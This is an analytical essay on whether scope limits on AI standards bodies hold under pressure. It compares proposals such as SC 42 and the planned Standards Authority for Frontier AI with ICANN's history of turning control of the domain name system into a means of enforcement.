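# Scope limits on multistakeholder bodies that set AI standards, and how they hold under pressure

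## What a scope limit is and why AI standards bodies raise the question

A scope limit is a rule that confines a standards body to certain matters, or names matters it may not decide. Standards bodies draft and publish agreed specifications and test methods, such as the shape of a plug, a way of measuring a car's fuel consumption, or the steps of a security audit. Governments let private groups write these documents partly because most of them are voluntary, and partly because they expect the groups to keep to technical matters.

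A committee that sets out only to measure AI models can end up deciding which ones are allowed, even if nobody meant to give it that power. Suppose it agrees on a way to measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack. If it then sets a pass mark, and cloud providers and ministries refuse every model that misses it, the committee has in effect decided which models a company may build and sell. If the same happened with a test for hateful or misleading answers, the committee would in effect decide what a model may say.

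In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would take this path on purpose. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment was shown to work, a model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. The body would then control a bottleneck, an approval that others cannot do without.

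The usual answer is to divide the work. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes international standards bodies turning shared principles into technical requirements, governments writing and enforcing obligations, and independent evaluators checking compliance. Who does what remains unsettled. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards can show firms how to comply with a regulation but cannot extend it. It also concedes that some participants use standards projects to push their own policy or trade agendas. That concession carries more weight than the principle because the ICC wants governments to rely on market-driven standards.

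AI strains this arrangement more than railways did. Track gauge is a matter of technical coordination, meaning agreement on formats, interfaces or measurements so that separate systems work together or can be compared. Railway companies have their own reasons to agree on a gauge. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that there has been little demand for such standards in advanced AI, since one company's model seldom has to connect to another's. Much more effort has gone into standards that make AI safer or more ethical, or that reconcile the rules of different countries. Companies typically adopt safety standards only under pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. Unlike a rail gauge, an AI standard is therefore likely to involve a judgement about how much risk to accept, and someone is likely to be looking for a way to enforce it.

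### The basic terms

A standard is a document that sets agreed rules, specifications or test methods for common and repeated use. The USB-C specification, for example, lets a phone and a charger from different makers fit together. Standards need not concern hardware or software. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, include management standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes and handle its risks. The official definition, which Roberts and Ziosi adopt, also requires approval by a recognised body. Some scholars drop that condition and count the rules of informal expert groups and business consortia. This matters for AI because consortia write much of the guidance that companies follow.

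A consensus standard is one that participants adopt by general agreement, after addressing sustained objections, rather than by simple majority or decree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work this way. Under their joint rules for committees, consensus need not mean unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. Each committee's leaders judge whether agreement exists.

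A standards body is a private, intergovernmental or mixed organisation that drafts and publishes standards. The British Standards Institution, for example, writes British standards and represents the United Kingdom at ISO. ISO has one member organisation per country, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*.

"Multistakeholder" has no settled definition. Mueller and Yoo take it to mean, roughly, that two or more classes of participant share authority over a matter of public concern. A school board on which parents, teachers and council officials all vote would qualify, but a council that decides alone after a public meeting would not. ISO is a borderline case by that test. Consumers International and the Partnership on AI have liaison status with its AI subcommittee, which lets them propose new work and nominate experts, but only national bodies can vote. Other interests affect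 the votes only as far as each national delegation takes them into account.

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its founders, members or government give it in a charter, bylaw, contract or statute. If the residents of a street ask three neighbours to mark out parking bays, for example, that request is the neighbours' mandate. Mission creep is the gradual growth of a body's activity beyond its mandate without any formal decision to expand it. It has happened on the street if, a year later, the neighbours are telling people what size of van they may own, without the residents ever having agreed to that at a meeting.

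### Four kinds of limit

A limit by subject confines a body to named topics. ISO and IEC limit their committees this way, and define a committee's scope as a precise statement of the limits of its work. The wider the topic, the less such a statement excludes. The AI subcommittee, SC 42, belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. Its published scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", followed by two tasks, which are to lead JTC 1's AI programme and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. It lists no exclusions. Under ISO/IEC rules, the scope of a product committee covers the whole subject unless it mentions a particular aspect, such as terminology or test methods. SC 42 is not quite a product committee, but the wording of its scope suggests the same reading.

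The subcommittee has read its scope broadly. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme, and ISO's technical management board approved. IEC saw no need to act because it considered societal concerns already covered by its original approval. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes how the subcommittee gathers business, regulatory, policy and ethical requirements and translates them into technical ones. By the autumn of 2025 the subcommittee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. The work covers bias, explainability, environmental sustainability and the reporting of AI incidents. This kind of scope separates AI from other subjects but does not separate technical questions about AI from political ones, so it cannot keep the work from moving into political questions.

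A limit by function leaves the subject open and restricts what the body may do about it. For example, the body might be allowed to write tests but not to approve products. ISO/IEC rules set such a limit for standards that need a registrar to run a registration service, such as handing out codes. An ISO or IEC committee may write the standard and supervise the registrar, but it may not help provide the service or hear appeals in disputes between the registrar and its users. ISO/IEC explain the ban on hearing appeals by saying that people might otherwise think ISO or IEC is responsible for the service. For AI, the corresponding steps are writing a test for a dangerous capability, running it, and deciding what happens to a model that fails. A functional limit has to specify which of these steps the body may take.

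A prohibition names something the body may never do, whatever the subject. For example, a group that coordinates web addresses might have a rule that it shall not regulate the content found at them. ISO/IEC scopes can carry a similar-looking line beginning "Excluded", but the examples ISO/IEC supply all pass the excluded topic to another of their own committees. These exclusions decide which engineers do the work and don't reserve anything for a parliament. An outsider can quote a true prohibition in a complaint, but the two sides in a dispute will seldom agree on what counts as "content" or "policy".

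The last kind of limit restricts which people or firms the standards apply to. The Hassabis plan exempts start-ups and academic systems but covers every frontier-class model from any country, open or closed. If the body itself sets the threshold for frontier-class models, it can extend its reach by lowering that threshold, without amending the charter.

Founders can combine these limits. Limits by function and by prohibition matter most for keeping tests from becoming permissions. A limit by subject alone does not prevent this, because a body confined to "AI safety" can decide which models are safe enough to release without leaving its subject.

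### Where a limit is written and who can enforce it

Where founders write a limit largely determines who can act on a breach. If the limit is in the charter or bylaws, enforcement falls first to the body's own board and members. Outsiders can enforce it only if the bylaws let them file complaints or a court is willing to hear them. If the limit appears only in a mission statement or a launch speech, enforcement depends on participants who are willing to object.

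ISO and IEC supervise scopes through a hierarchy. A parent committee defines the scope of each subcommittee, which must fall within the parent's own scope. A technical management board above the parent approves the scopes of technical committees and any changes to them. It also considers appeals over decisions on new projects and drafts. This supervision is real, but the supervisors also work in standards. The ISO/IEC rules describe a scope mainly as a way to direct queries to the right committee and to keep two committees from doing the same work. They add that it can also help guard against straying outside the authorised field.

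A contract gives the power to the other party. A government that pays a private body to run a register can withhold money or decline to renew, and it keeps this power for as long as the contract lasts. A statute involves regulators and courts, and the legislature can change the limit again. European law has a mixed arrangement for harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards give users a presumption of conformity with the law only after the Commission has reviewed them and cited them in the EU's Official Journal.

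### Four outcomes

When a scope limit comes under pressure, it is held, eroded, redrawn or displaced. For example, suppose toy makers, paediatricians and parents' groups set up a body to write test methods for the small magnets in toys. Its charter forbids it to approve or ban any toy. After a few years, a large retailer asks it for a list of safe toys.

If the body declines and continues to publish only test methods, the limit has held. If its staff begin posting the names of toys that passed, and shops soon stock only those, the limit has eroded, because the body has exceeded it without amending the charter. If the members debate the matter, vote to strike the sentence from the charter and open an approvals office, they have redrawn the limit. Displacement occurs if the body declines, but the retailer and its rivals found a labelling company that approves toys based on the body's tests.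 The charter is then intact, but another organisation does the disputed work.

A held limit and a displaced one look the same in the body's minutes, so an observer has to go to the shops to tell them apart. Erosion and redrawing may both end in the same approvals office, but with redrawing someone took the decision openly, so people who disliked it knew whom to blame. Redrawing is not a failure in itself, since founders can draw a limit in the wrong place. One case can also pass through two outcomes, as when members amend a charter years later to match what the staff already do. The Beijing resolution on societal concerns is harder to classify. SC 42 passed it while ISO and IEC were still completing the subcommittee's establishment, so it is better to treat it as part of the original mandate than as a redrawing.

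### Who sets AI standards in late 2026

SC 42 has the widest remit, AI as a whole, and its business plan lists 75 national bodies, 49 as full members and 26 as observers. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces the committee's scope, which covers AI and the related use of data. The scope also directs JTC 21 to serve European market and societal needs and to underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", so the committee does not exceed its scope by supporting policy.

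The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops AI standards in line with executive orders and federal law, according to the ICC paper. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of the testing of frontier models, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership and lets anyone take part. Mueller and Yoo say it covers the core and application-layer protocols of the internet.

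Industry consortia work alongside these bodies on narrower subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading AI developers, issues technical reports on frontier safety, MLCommons produces benchmarks, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity works on ways to show where digital content came from. Roberts and Ziosi observe that documents from groups like the Forum and MLCommons often work much like formal standards. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join a more traditional consensus project on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, run by INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards.

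Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the newest of these bodies, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is intended to cover testing before release, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors.

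## The case that a narrow technical mandate can be kept

People who propose a new standards body often promise that it will keep to technical matters. The US government relied on that idea in its 1998 White Paper, the policy statement that led to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, gives it as a strength of his plan that the body would be "technically focused". The argument behind the promise has four premises:

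1. Some questions about a technology have answers that competent people can agree on, whatever their politics.
2. A body that decides only those questions needs less democratic authority than a regulator or a parliament.
3. If nobody has to adopt the body's standards, users will abandon it when it oversteps.
4. A written limit gives people who object to an overstep something to appeal to.

If all four premises are true, a narrow mandate ought to last. Outsiders have little reason to fight over the body, and if it exceeds its mandate anyway, its users and its own rules can pull it back. Most writers who defend this view rely on one or two of the premises, and the one who comes closest to holding all four was writing about the internet.

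### Questions that experts can settle

In October 2004 the IETF, whose volunteers write the internet's core protocols, published *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004), which gives its goal as making the internet work better. That goal alone excludes very little, since even cheaper electricity might serve it. Two further conditions narrow the scope. The work must concern protocols and practices that engineers expect to be widely deployed and work together on the internet, in secure and scalable form, or to become part of its infrastructure. The IETF must also be competent to do the work, and it should not try to lead where it lacks and cannot gather the knowledge to make a technically sound standard.

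Competence is an attractive test because nobody has to define "policy" to apply it. Engineers can usually tell whether they know how to stop two mail servers from losing each other's messages. If they disagree, they can build a solution and test it. The IETF's motto is "rough consensus and running code", and this approach has a good record. Mueller and Yoo recall that ISO planned a complete network architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments, but it proved far too complex to be practical. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, it lost to protocols that IETF engineers had tried on real networks.

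The IETF's test is better at stopping a body from doing work badly than at stopping it from doing someone else's work, because the word "gather" allows a body that lacks competence in a subject to recruit people who have it. An AI standards body that included economists, ethicists and lawyers could pass the test on matters its founders never had in mind.

Alvestrand accepts that engineers bring their values to the work. "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF," he writes. Its community favours decentralised control, power for users at the edges of the network and the sharing of resources, and he says these preferences have little to do with what is technically possible. So the premise requires experts who share enough values for evidence to settle most of what is left, even if they aren't neutral. The IETF could perhaps count on that among volunteers building an open network,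 but a committee that seats a frontier developer, a bank, a consumer group and a ministry probably can't.

*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) lists what an AI standard should contain: performance requirements, disclosures about training data, methods of validation, protection against attacks, and acceptable levels of risk. Much of this is engineering, but testing alone can't settle what level of risk is acceptable. A model that is right 99.999% of the time still errs about once in 100,000 uses, and a committee that has measured that rate must still judge whether it is low enough. Yoo proposes that suppliers declare what risk they regard as acceptable and give customers the information to decide for themselves. That would keep the standards body out of the choice. It works well when the customer bears the risk, but less well when a model helps someone attack a hospital,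 because the hospital never chose the supplier.

*Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) defends the existing standards bodies but accepts that AI standards are "socio-technical", unlike the design of a mechanical part. That is consistent with the premise, which is only that some questions have expert answers. The premise would fail if the record showed that committee members who accept the same definitions and test results still split by employer, country or cause over what the standard should require. A few such splits would do little harm, but if the body could not finish its main documents without resolving them, it would have no purely technical job to keep to.

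### Less power, less need for a vote

The IETF has no electorate, and its participants count as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country. Alvestrand's definition of a standard helps explain why this has seemed tolerable. For anyone who wants to do a certain thing, he writes, "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not try to make people use the description or police those who do. It also claims no control over protocols that other organisations maintain, even where they affect the internet. These limits mean that, at least on paper, a citizen who dislikes an IETF standard loses very little.

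A body can also try to reduce its need for authority by choosing a subject on which people already agree. Governments with opposite views on free speech, for example, can still agree that nobody should lose control of a dangerous system. Bayer (2026) takes this approach in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. The European Union would start the organisation, and states, companies, researchers and civil society would run it together. Its only task would be to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because governments do not agree about them, and warns the EU against writing its own values into the charter. Bayer writes that a focus on frontier risk would aim at "transcending value-laden ethical conflicts".

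The charter would contain a few commitments on transparency, non-malicious deployment and minimum safeguards. Regions or industries that wanted more could sign further agreements among themselves, so a European demand for stricter rules need not become a fight over the charter. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes something similar, with a binding core that covers only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only in systems above a threshold of compute and capability. Its precedent is the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set common rules for the banks big enough to bring down the world's financial system, while each country kept control of its other banking rules. This is some evidence that states can agree on a narrow core without agreeing on everything else.

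Bayer's enforcement plan, however, is hard to reconcile with the narrow mandate. Bayer thinks international law is too weak to secure compliance, so he wants the organisation to control a bottleneck by licensing the APIs of high-risk models, the interfaces through which other software uses them. A developer that broke the principles could lose its registration or its access keys. Bayer also suggests a new internet domain, .aiapi, for licensed interfaces. He models the plan on the contracts that AI companies already impose on their customers, which forbid military, surveillance and disinformation uses, and the organisation "would extend this logic". But enforcing such bans requires someone to decide what counts as disinformation, or as malicious, and governments disagree about that as much as they do about privacy.

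Bayer also expects API control to secure the "ethical use" of frontier systems, and says the organisation could eventually add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. The narrow mandate is therefore partly a way of getting started. The proposed safeguards against capture would let states veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement, prevent companies from defining the risk categories alone, and give stakeholders rights of appeal. These provisions distribute power but do not define where catastrophic risk ends, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary there.

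Disputes over work that everybody places inside the mandate could refute the link between narrowness and authority. For example, governments might all accept that a body may test models for help with biological weapons, but refuse to recognise its results unless they get votes on the committee. Its narrow subject would then have given it no authority. The first refusal of a licence would test Bayer's version. If members divided over it as they do over privacy, the mandate would only have postponed the conflict over values.

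### The freedom to leave

Mueller and Yoo borrow an idea from the economist Charles Tiebout, who pictured residents moving to whichever town offers the public services they prefer. Firms and engineers can likewise switch between standards and between standards bodies. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but users preferred the range and speed of Wi-Fi. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers tired of the IETF's slow pace and what he called its "endless philosophical rat holes", so they left and founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

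The developers in the W3C story left the IETF because it was slow and talkative, so the story is not quite an example of mission creep. It still shows that a standards body can lose important contributors when it stops serving them, and a body that wandered into politics could presumably lose them the same way. Kerry adds that adoption in the marketplace is the main test of a standard's quality. Participants also told Kerry that when Chinese delegations tried to game international standards bodies, they mostly failed because the process weeded out weak proposals. This suggests that the process can stop bad engineering, but it might easily pass a well-drafted standard on a subject the body should have left alone.

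Mueller and Yoo do not think companies can easily leave a standards body, and they have reason to hope this is right, because critics worry that companies will drift towards whichever body writes the softest rules. In reply, they imagine industry moving to a lenient body while academics and civil society groups stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that used the lenient standard would then risk a public backlash, followed by regulation. This is plausible, but it weakens the threat of leaving as a check on overreach. A company that left over a point of principle would look much like one dodging safety rules, so the pressure that keeps companies from fleeing a strict body would also keep them in one that had exceeded its mandate.

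The law can further discourage companies from abandoning a standard, even a voluntary one. Mueller and Yoo note that a company sued for negligence may cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of reasonable care. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept AI companies' proposal for a common standards framework, bring in civil society and make the results enforceable. If governments take that advice, companies will no longer be free to leave, and this part of the case for a narrow mandate will no longer hold.

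Low turnover among a body's users doesn't show whether it can keep a narrow mandate, since contented users stay too. The case would be weakened if users said publicly that a body had overstepped but kept adopting its standards because a customer, an insurer or a ministry left them no real choice.

### A text to appeal to

Alvestrand explains that an organisation of several thousand people needs a written mission because its leaders often have to decide things without consulting everyone. They can use the mission to judge whether an action would help, hinder or be irrelevant to the organisation's purpose, and an objector at a meeting can apply the same test. The IETF published its mission statement as a Best Current Practice, a formal class of document (RFC Editor, *BCP 95*).

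It is less clear what an objector can win by appealing on grounds of scope. Alvestrand describes the IETF's appeals procedure as a way of detecting breaches of two principles, technical competence and open process, and does not mention scope. An objector can probably raise scope as a question of competence, because under that principle the IETF writes only about matters on which it is competent to speak. Engineers are more likely to take "we don't know how to do this" seriously than "this is politics", but the argument fails if they do know how.

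A clear limit may also help before anyone appeals. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which concerns the intergovernmental AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park, argues that a clear scope attracts participants and avoids duplicated work, and that a mandate is stronger when countries explicitly agree to it. But the wording has to exclude something. The scope of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, covers the whole field and would give an objector almost nothing to quote. Even a real exclusion depends on how people interpret it. Kerry points out that the US standards strategy reserves a leading role for the federal government on national security, and fears that a broad reading of "national security" could erode the country's commitment to standards led by industry and other stakeholders.

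A written limit would prove worthless if objectors cited it in time, to someone with the power to act, and the body still went ahead without amending it. Amending it would be different, because the members would have changed the limit openly.

### If the limit fails

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards by comparing them with traditional regulation. They describe an ideal regime that is expert, quick, cheap to enforce and democratically accountable, but say no institution could be all of these at once, since accountability usually slows decisions. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" fallacy for the mistake of rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one. So they ask which imperfect option is "second-best", and compare the two on four dimensions.

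| Dimension | Advantage they see in private standards | What they concede |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance architecture | Rival standards compete, and firms can drop a poor one | Firms may ignore standards that cost money, or favour lenient bodies |
| Stakeholder involvement | The people who build AI contribute what they know | Large companies can dominate through knowledge and money |
| Agility | Bodies can revise a document without a legislative procedure | Haste can produce untested standards and shut out slower participants |
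| Scale | Standards cross borders without a treaty | Governments try to steer them for national advantage |

Mueller and Yoo's best example of private bodies' advantage over governments in agility is the EU's AI Act. Legislators spent over a year drafting it on the assumption that developers build each AI system for a particular use, then had to overhaul the draft when ChatGPT appeared. The advantage is smaller on scale. Mueller and Yoo grant that AI needs worldwide uniformity less than the internet does, and that governments could arguably harmonise rules better than private bodies if they could agree.

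Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the standards would not be binding, and that a standard against biased decisions may bring a company costs and no early return. They rely on existing liability law, public opinion and, above all, the threat of regulation to compensate for this, so their private system needs a government that can credibly threaten to regulate.

Mueller and Yoo respond to concerns about capture by arguing that regulators suffer from it too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the US environmental regulator than public-interest groups had. They also think that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and will check one another. That seems right for many disputes, but it offers little protection when all of those companies want a weak standard. Mueller and Yoo admit that this rivalry does not stop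 industry from drowning out everyone else.

They look to the rules of participation for legitimacy. Under the usual definition of consensus, civil society groups could make up 15% of a body, object almost unanimously, and still lose. Requiring consensus within each class of participant would prevent this. They are unimpressed by ISO and IEC, partly because these organizations rely on national bodies and partly because a copy of the main AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs.

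None of this depends much on a narrow scope. Mueller and Yoo want standards for impact assessments, procurement and companies' internal accountability as well as for test methods. They acknowledge that a benchmark for bias involves a judgement about how much risk of discrimination to accept, and would have participants negotiate such judgements inside the standards body, provided the process is open enough. They list the "appropriate scope" of standards among the unanswered questions, but their examples concern the stages of an AI system's life at which standards should apply, not what a standards body must never decide.

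Evidence that scope limits give way under pressure would therefore seriously weaken Bayer's proposal but only slightly weaken Mueller and Yoo's. Theirs is more vulnerable to evidence that, in practice, companies cannot leave or the wider public never gets to take part.

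## The case that technical control draws in policy

People who trust a narrow mandate count on users to leave a body that oversteps. Many scholars who doubt such mandates studied ICANN, which hardly anyone on the internet can leave. In their view, a technical body's control matters more than its charter. If nobody can do without what the body controls, someone with an unrelated grievance will see it as an easy place to enforce a rule and will ask for one small condition. Others then cite that condition as a precedent, until adding conditions becomes routine.

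### How a directory became a means of enforcement

ICANN controls the top of the domain name system, the internet's directory. Computers find one another by number, so when someone types a web address, the system looks up the matching number. Messages travel over many independent networks that have no centre, but *ICANN and Internet Governance* (Klein, 2002) explains that the directory needs one. If two directories gave different numbers for the same name, nobody could be sure where a message would go. The directory therefore has a single master list, the root, which leads to every other entry through lists such as .com. A computer that loses its entry still runs, but hardly anyone can find it.

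Klein, drawing on the political scientist Robert Dahl, says that governing requires an authority, laws, sanctions and a jurisdiction. The directory came close to supplying all four. Whoever ran the root could make a decision, write it into the contract that people signed to get a name, delete the names of those who broke the contract, and reach everyone in the directory. To become a regulator, an administrator only had to make the contracts cover more subjects, which required no new technology.

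Trademark owners were the first outsiders to benefit. In the 1990s speculators registered names that matched well-known brands and held them for profit. Trademark law is national, but a company might have to sue a speculator in another country. Post (2015), in *Internet Infrastructure & IP Censorship*, lists the obstacles: someone has to decide whose law applies, a court in one country has to get its judgment enforced in another, and no set of courts could handle tens of thousands of such disputes. The directory avoided these obstacles because one set of rules could apply everywhere and changing a database entry enforced the decision.

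The US government's 1998 White Paper had already identified the problem as one for the new body to address. In 1999 ICANN adopted the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which required anyone registering a name in .com, .net or .org to agree in advance to arbitration if a trademark owner anywhere in the world complained. ICANN's contracts with registrars, the companies that sell domain names, required them to include this clause in their contracts with customers. An arbitrator could not award damages but could cancel a name or transfer it to the complainant.

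*Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin, 2000) describes how the procedure favoured trademark owners. A complaint could cost under $1,000, and the complainant chose the arbitration firm from ICANN's list, which gave the firms a reason to please complainants. Most cases took 45 days or less. A registrant who lost had ten days to file a court case, while a trademark owner who lost could file at any time within the ordinary limits for lawsuits.

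Esther Dyson, ICANN's first chair, said that ICANN "governs the plumbing, not the people". Froomkin agrees that this described much of its work. Engineers can work out, for example, how many new endings like .com the root can safely hold. But he denies that rewriting the legal rights in more than twenty million registration contracts was technical coordination.

The registrars' contract limited which ICANN policies registrars had to follow. Klein calls the contract a "blank check" because it obliged registrars to follow all policies ICANN adopted, but the full clause, which he prints in a note, covers only matters that need a uniform answer to keep the system working, some rules for registrars, and disputes over the registration of names "as opposed to the use of such domain names". The limit therefore kept ICANN from regulating how people used their names, but the drafters had allowed it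 to act on the trademark owners' grievance.

Post calls the UDRP a "proof of concept". By 2013 arbitrators had disposed of more than 50,000 cases from 175 countries. In 2011 members of the US Congress introduced two bills, SOPA and PIPA, that would have let courts order internet providers, registrars and others to stop the names of foreign piracy sites from working. The bills targeted what was on a site, whereas UDRP cases concerned the name itself. A huge public campaign defeated the bills, but the Department of Homeland Security went on seizing thousands of names under forfeiture law by ordering the companies that keep the lists of names to redirect visitors. Stanford CIS (2018) describes a further step, in which trade associations and internet companies privately agree to block sites without a court order. These agreements began with services like search engines and payment processors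 and have since reached the domain name system.

It is hard to prove that the trademark policy caused any of this, since prosecutors could have thought of seizing domain names on their own. But the order of events fits the theory, because each new use had less to do with handing out names than the one before.

### Where the critics disagree

Klein worries mainly that ICANN had strong means of enforcement but a weak claim to use them, and he declines to judge whether the UDRP was a good policy. ICANN's first nine directors were chosen in a closed process, and that board adopted the UDRP before users had elected anyone. Klein also expected further requests from groups as varied as owners of celebrity names, tax collectors and governments at war. Some directors from developing countries told him privately that they would support using domain fees to make internet access cheaper in poor countries.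 Control of a bottleneck also attracts requests for good causes like this one, which a board may find harder to refuse.

Froomkin blames the US Department of Commerce, which controlled the root and lent most of that control to ICANN by contract. He argues that this was illegal whether or not the department kept the final say over ICANN's policies. If it did, it was regulating without the public notice, comment and court review that federal law requires. If it didn't, it had handed public power to a private group, which the Constitution forbids. Neither objection applies to purely technical work under government supervision, so Froomkin, unlike Klein, sees value in a scope limit. In a later reply to critics, Froomkin again proposed narrowing ICANN's role to true standard-making and technical coordination.

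Froomkin considers several ways to limit ICANN's role. The department could order ICANN to stick to technical questions, or give it a list of things it must not do, such as reducing the legal rights of people who register names. Either way, the department would have to enforce the limits itself. Alternatively, ICANN's contracts could let every domain name holder sue when ICANN broke its promises. That would create several million enforcers, but might keep ICANN permanently in court. He thinks that people can usually tell a technical matter from a political one, and that it is harder to find someone with the power and the motive to object.

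Weinberg (2001), in *Geeks and Greeks*, also rejects the claim that ICANN did mere technical management, but looks to representation for a remedy. He draws on Aristotle, who was not a democrat in the modern sense but saw representative structures as a check on elites and wealth, and as a source of competing views. Froomkin instead hopes that a narrower task would make representation less necessary, because truly technical issues have little need for a popular vote. The two remedies could conflict, because elected directors would answer to voters who may want things outside the mandate.

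*Internet Architecture as Proxy for State Power* (DeNardis, 2015) treats ICANN as only one of many places where technical control draws in policy. DeNardis separates policy questions that arise in the ordinary running of the directory from attempts to use it for aims unrelated to keeping the internet working. She puts trademark disputes in the first group, whereas Post treats the UDRP, ICANN's policy for resolving those disputes, as the model for everything that followed. DeNardis has a point, because anyone who hands out unique names has to decide who gets them. But ICANN could still have given names to whoever asked first and left trademark owners to the courts.

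DeNardis's clearest example of an outside aim is a government that wants to block a site whose name is listed by a foreign company. The government can't command that company, so it tells local network operators to give false answers when their customers look up the name. ICANN takes no part in this and breaks no rule. The result is displacement. DeNardis and Musiani (2016), in *Governance by Infrastructure*, describe the wider change as a shift from governance of infrastructure to governance by infrastructure. DeNardis warns that once altering the directory becomes normal, it will be difficult to go back.

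### Growth from inside

In these accounts the pressure comes mostly from outsiders, whereas Barnett and Finnemore looked inside the organisations in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They objected to the common view that governments create international organisations to solve shared problems and will close any that fail. Many organisations have missions so vague that nobody can say whether they have succeeded, and face no serious threat of closure. Their staff also help to define the problems they work on, such as what "development" means or who counts as a refugee. Accounts of the UN refugee agency routinely note that its autonomy and authority have grown.

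In Barnett and Finnemore's account, staff can enlarge an organisation's work while sincerely following its rules and its idea of the mission. They are wary of explanations that assume what an organisation wants, such as a bigger budget.

Members often have their own reasons to accept a wider scope. An existing body already has a budget, a staff and a membership, while negotiations over a new one may fail, so a government with a new problem tends to take it to the existing one. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, made the best-known complaint about the result in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), arguing that the Bank had taken on too many tasks for anyone to manage.

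A committee can expand its scope without controlling a bottleneck. Even if everyone is free to ignore its documents, it can add bias, then the environment, then labour conditions to its programme. This may waste its members' time, but the committee can't force anything on outsiders. Barnett and Finnemore also limit their argument to intergovernmental organisations, so it may apply less well to a private body that has to keep its funders happy.

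### Why overreach is possible but not certain

Post thinks it "virtually inevitable" that people will find new ways to use the domain name system for enforcement. The main counterargument is that a bottleneck makes overreach possible but not certain. SOPA and PIPA failed even though the technical means existed and the bills had powerful supporters. ICANN has publicly refused to make registrars suspend names over blasphemy or hate speech. The Department of Commerce could have used its control of the root to serve foreign policy when considering the Palestinian domain, .ps, but it approved the domain. Barnett and Finnemore likewise say their own theory can explain why some behaviour is possible or even probable, but yields no laws of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow".

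The theory can still be tested. A bottleneck's value to an outsider depends on how many users would accept a new condition rather than leave, so the outsider gains little where leaving is easy. If the theory is right, scope limits should erode most where leaving is hardest.

Leaving the root was hard partly because a rival directory is of little use until other people consult it. Anyone can set one up, and Musiani notes that a site whose name the authorities have seized might stay reachable through one. Froomkin reports that Network Solutions, which ran .com, was perhaps the only company able to launch a rival root with instant worldwide acceptance. In 1999 it promised the Department of Commerce not to do so while their agreement lasted.

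The early spread of the UDRP gives the prediction some support. It was compulsory in .com, .net and .org, which by Klein's figures held about 23 million of the roughly 30 million names registered in October 2000. In country domains such as .uk and .fr, the local managers could decide, and only some had adopted it when Klein wrote. But national governments also claimed authority over those domains, and ICANN had signed few contracts with their managers, so the difference may owe as much to a rival authority as to exit. Some managers also adopted the policy voluntarily, presumably because they liked it.

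Exit can also become easier over time. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) lists subsidizing new network connections as one strategy states use to get around points that others control. A body that uses its bottleneck too freely may give its users a reason to build around it, though for something like the root that could take many years.

A body that nobody can leave but that turns down outsiders' requests for decades would count against the theory. So would a body that is easy to leave but whose conditions spread anyway. A voluntary committee that only lengthens its list of topics would not be a counterexample, because Barnett and Finnemore's account already explains that.

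### Would an AI testing body hold a bottleneck?

An AI testing body would control a bottleneck only if developers needed its approval and had no acceptable substitute. The internet needs one consistent directory, but AI models do not need one common test, because a model will still run if two laboratories give it different scores. A body that writes tests, or even runs them and publishes the results, may be influential, but a developer can ignore it.

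The body's approval would become a bottleneck if a law required it, as in the later stage of Hassabis's plan, or if enough cloud companies, insurers and government buyers insisted on it. The body would have less power if they also accepted certificates from rival bodies, and more if it could withdraw a pass after release. It could then add conditions for as long as the model was on sale, much as ICANN could by updating its contracts.

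Suppose a body had that power, and record companies believed that developers were training models on their songs without permission. Because suing every developer would be slow, the companies might ask the body to require a signed statement about training data before it tests a model. The request would be easy to grant and would have a technical justification, since testers need to know whether a model has already seen the test questions. A privacy regulator could then ask for a line about personal data. Later, a ministry might want to know how the model answers questions about elections, and it could point out that the statement already covers more than safety.

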